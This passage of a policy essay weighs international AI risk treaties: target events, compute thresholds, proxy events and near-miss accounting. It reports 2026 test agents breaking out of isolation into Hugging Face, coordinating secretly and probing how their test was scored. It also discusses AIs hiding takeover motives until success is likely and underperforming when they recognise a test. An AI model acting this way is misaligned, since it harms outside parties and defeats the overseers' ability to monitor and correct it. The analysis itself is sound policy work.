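| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that evades oversight | None | United States only |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Pandemics, disinformation, unemployment, rights violations and others | None | Not a government text |
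| Finland and Norway, September 2026 | AI outside human control, break-ins to real systems | None | Neither signed |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | AI incidents | None reported | Both |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Procedures for managing risk | None reported | United States, with six companies |
| Paris, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control | None | Neither signed |
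| Strategic Foresight Group, 2026 | Four "ultimate risks" | Training compute only | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Extinction through premature superintelligence | Training compute only | Proposal |

In *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, scientists, former politicians and others asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. That deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement, because five weeks before it the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was asking states to develop a common framework within a year (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*).

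The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes a compact limited to four risks. GCSP lists them as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. It says these are risks "nobody disputes", but calls the last one the most debated and the hardest to define.

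The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has drafted an agreement to prevent a single event, the creation of superintelligent AI before people know how to control it. MIRI's researchers expect such an event to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also ban clusters of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.

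Both proposals set thresholds for computation. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, while the Strategic Foresight Group's compact would begin extra scrutiny at about 10^26. A run of 10^25 operations would be illegal under MIRI's draft but would receive no extra scrutiny under the compact. MIRI sets its limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and it considers a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The choice of target event therefore still matters even when the parties measure only computation.

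### A narrow event or a broad one

The best argument for choosing a narrowly defined event is that every government would lose from it, as with extinction or a pandemic started by terrorists. This is less true of the other dangers on the Strategic Foresight Group's list, because governments themselves carry out cyberattacks and spread propaganda. GCSP notes that hostile states already use advanced models to automate attacks.

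A narrowly defined event also avoids some disputes about values. Governments disagree about which speech counts as disinformation and how much unemployment is tolerable, but few would dispute that the release of a deadly pathogen was harmful. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* seems too broad for a budget because it lists both engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, which the parties would have to define, and probably negotiate, separately.

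MIRI's researchers suggest that countries could support a halt to large training runs for different reasons. A halt would reduce misuse and sudden unemployment as well as the risk of an AI takeover, so governments that don't expect a takeover might still support one. This approach suits a ban on an activity better than a risk budget, because a government that wanted to limit unemployment would gain nothing from a low estimate of extinction risk.

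GCSP argues that civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical measures and later expanded. Disease surveillance also shows how a short, fixed list can fail. The World Health Organization's 1969 rules covered six diseases, and by 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever were left. SARS wasn't on the list when it appeared in 2002, so governments had no duty under the rules to report it. In 2005 governments extended the rules to any outbreak that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. An AI treaty could use a similar test to decide what states must report, even if the budget covered only one or two events.

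The case for defining the event broadly starts with the states that expect to be harmed. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. She thought it should, and she wanted a switch to turn off any system her government buys. Guterres warned there that power was moving from states to a few companies and individuals. A budget that limited only the risk of extinction would address neither leader's concerns, except perhaps as a side effect.

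Whether a treaty needs small states such as Barbados depends on the event it covers. MIRI's researchers think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country, because those two lead AI development. That is plausible for loss of control at the frontier. Preventing misuse could require help from small states too, because an attacker could run an open-weight model almost anywhere and stopping him might depend on the local police. Governments are more likely to help prevent misuse if the treaty also covers something their own voters worry about.

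A broadly defined event also provides evidence sooner. Banks lose money to AI-assisted fraud every year, so a government could see before the next election whether a policy was working.

But so far, getting more states to agree has meant agreeing on less. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the Delhi statement "another round of generic voluntary promises". The organisers in Bridgetown kept military AI off the agenda, yet InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that three dangers worry Finland's president, Alexander Stubb: lethal autonomous systems, biological weapons made with AI's help, and cyberattacks by agents. He and his Norwegian counterpart chose not to ask for a pause, and he said that neither of them was predicting doom. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*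 reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by late November, compared with 17 states for the Paris declaration.

### Specific pathways or talk of doom?

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, both experienced critics of environmental alarm, think the debate about AI safety has focused far too much on extinction. They want analysts to describe how each catastrophe would actually happen. They argue that when analysts do this, new risks tend to look much like old ones, and the remedies are more familiar.

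They take a 2025 RAND Corporation study as an example. RAND's researchers ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. But they considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases. The two writers wonder why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be unthinkable.

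This is a good argument against a budget that covers only extinction, but not against budgets in general. The writers' own standard, catastrophe by a stated route, could serve as a target event. It would also make causal disputes easier to settle, because the treaty would specify the routes in advance.

One reply is that a list of routes contains only those that people have thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, often compares superintelligence to a strong chess program. An amateur can be sure of losing to it without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison supports worrying about a system much more capable than people, but it doesn't give a value of p. Our confidence about chess comes from thousands of games against such programs, and we have no similar record with superintelligence.

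RAND's study also shows that analysts can study extinction through specific routes. RAND used its scenarios to identify four things an AI system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintenance, and the ability to deceive or persuade people to avoid detection. A monitoring body could look for at least the last three long before anyone died.

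Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of AI companies, not of a technology. He says a treaty would take years, whereas the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws on AI and hacking, with prison sentences for executives. He is probably right about the speed. His remedy would work best against harms that courts can deal with afterwards. It would work less well if a company's managers sincerely believed their system was safe, and fines can't compensate anyone for extinction.

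### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose the parties agree on an event and it doesn't happen. If its yearly probability is constant at q, the chance of n years without it is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the true probability is no higher than q, the parties need that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about

n = 3/q years

If a treaty allows an event once in twenty years, states would need about 60 years without one to have good evidence that the limit is being met. For a limit of 1% a century, they would need about 30,000 years. Even a record that long wouldn't help with extinction, because anyone alive to check it would find no extinctions. The yearly probability also isn't constant, because AI systems keep changing.

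A monitoring body therefore has to use proxy events. Some are smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills three people. Others are near misses, which could have done serious harm but did not, as when engineers cut off an agent that has reached the controls of a power station. A measured capability can also serve as a proxy without any incident, as when a model passes a test of whether it can help a beginner grow a virus.

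Nuclear regulators have a method for near misses. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators noticed within about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since estimated, for each significant event, how likely it was to end in core damage. Adding up these probabilities gives a rough estimate of the number of accidents to expect:

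expected catastrophes ≈ sum of P(catastrophe given near miss i)

In a hypothetical year, companies report 200 minor escapes by AI agents, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and two serious ones, each with a 1 in 200 chance. The combined chance of a catastrophe is 0.002 + 0.01, or about 1.2%. The two serious escapes account for five-sixths of that risk, but a body that only counted incidents would have spent its time on the minor ones.

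Engineers can calculate such probabilities for a reactor because they know its parts and how often each one fails. For AI, they would mostly be guesses. Still, it seems easier for several experts to judge how close a real event came to catastrophe than to estimate the chance of doom.

### From small disasters to large ones

If large disasters follow the same pattern as small ones, the parties can extrapolate. A common assumption about F(N), the yearly frequency of events with at least N deaths, has the same form as the sliding limit on an F-N curve:

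F(N) = F(50) × (50/N)^a

For a limit, the parties choose a. Here they have to estimate it from the record, and small errors matter a great deal.

Suppose AI causes an event that kills 50 or more people once every twenty years, and analysts have data on 25 such events. If their best estimate of a is 1, its 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4.

| True value of a | Yearly chance of an event with at least 1 million deaths |
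|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 1 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1.4 | 1 in 21 million |

The highest figure is almost 3,000 times the lowest. It would also take 500 years to collect the 25 events. Analysts could collect 25 events sooner by including smaller incidents, but they would then be extrapolating even further.

The method gives usable estimates when it extrapolates less far beyond the data. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) fitted curves of this kind to the record of terrorist attacks since 1968. They estimated an 11–35% chance that an attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 would happen at some point in those four decades. That threefold range would be precise enough to act on for a misuse budget set at a few hundred or a few thousand deaths.

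The extrapolation is valid only if small and large events have similar causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on ordinary workplace injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Investigators found that managers had treated the injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a low injury rate did not show that an explosion was unlikely. Counting deaths from chatbots' bad medical advice might be just as uninformative about the risk of engineered pandemics.

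It also depends on nothing changing abruptly as events get larger. Infectious disease is a counterexample. If each infected person infects R others on average, and R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, which is two if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If R is above 1, the outbreak can spread through much of the world. A terrorist group could cause only small outbreaks for years, then make its pathogen slightly more transmissible and start a pandemic that no curve fitted to the earlier outbreaks would have predicted. The same would apply to AI agents that copied themselves slightly faster than people could delete them.

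An AI takeover may not be preceded by smaller attempts. A system that wanted power and could judge its chances would have good reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed, so there could be no attempts on record before the one that worked. But many systems with different abilities will be in use, and some might misjudge their chances and try too early. If a company responds to each failed attempt by training its models not to do that again, however, it may remove the visible attempts and leave the motive. Fewer incidents could then mean either that the systems were safer or that they had become better at waiting, and states couldn't tell which from the record alone.

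Measured capabilities help here because they don't depend on what a system chooses to attempt in the world. Finland and Norway's proposal to convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of ability follows this logic. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But AI capabilities are harder to measure than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh, because a model might recognise a test and underperform. Knowing that a system could take over also gives only an upper limit on the danger from it and doesn't show how far below that limit the real risk is.

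### The agent incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are the first substantial set of proxy events for loss of control. The best-known happened in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had communicated through an unauthorised message board. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

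The writers in Breakthrough Journal see no sign that the agents acted of their own volition. They explain that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment, with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. They add that every prominent incident has involved models in training or under test, not commercial products.

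That is a reasonable account of the cause, but a budget for loss of control doesn't depend on whether the agents acted of their own will. Without their operator's authorisation, they did something to a company that hadn't agreed to take part. The distinction between tests and products matters less than it seems, because the most capable systems exist inside companies for months before anyone can buy them, and they may be most dangerous then.

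| Target event | What the incidents show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, on the lowest definitions | It has already happened, more than once | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Loss of control with no clear way back | Isolation can fail and many agents can act together | Whether people would fail to stop a more capable group |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Agents can find and exploit weaknesses in real systems | Whether attackers can direct them as effectively, and anything about biology |
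| Sudden takeover | Agents can break rules, coordinate and hide what they did | Whether any system would seek lasting power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Very little, because the agents acted against their operator's wishes | Whether people will keep the ability to take decisions back |
| Extinction | Nothing beyond what they show about a takeover | Almost everything |

How much the incidents should raise an estimate of takeover risk depends on how likely they would have been if AI were not on course for a takeover. Suppose two people both start with a 5% probability that AI is on course for one, and both think the incidents would be 90% likely if it were. The first agrees with Breakthrough Journal that careless training would probably have produced the incidents anyway, and puts that chance at 60%. Her estimate rises to about 7%. The second puts it at only 10%, and his estimate rises to 32%.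 Both could be reasoning correctly from the same reports. A monitoring body could narrow this gap by asking forecasters to record, before the next round of tests, which incidents they expect and what they would conclude from each.

The number of such incidents can rise even as individual agents become safer. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and incidents rise fivefold, each agent will be half as likely to cause one, but a shared budget limits the total, which will still have risen fivefold. Incidents may also go uncounted where few people are looking for them. Head Topics cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, so an agent that broke into a bank in a poor country might never appear in the record.

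Companies will report less if each report counts against their share of the budget. American aviation had a similar problem, so in 1976 the regulator arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect confidential reports of near misses. The Paris signatories plan secure channels for whistleblowers and a public repository of non-sensitive test results. Neither gives a company much reason to report its embarrassing failures, which are the most useful ones to report.

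States may still find it easier to agree on a list of incidents than on a probability. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules against dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and their officers met every year to review violations, without having to agree on how likely a nuclear war was. The channel that the United States and China announced in September could work similarly if both governments report the same things. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for "common terminology", in the words of WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). GCSP offers a draft, which defines critical incidents to include stolen model parameters, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, and a significant loss of control, all to be reported within about 72 hours. It also includes "behaviors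 outside intended limits", which would cover a coding assistant deleting the wrong file, an incident that two rival governments would be unlikely to alert each other to.
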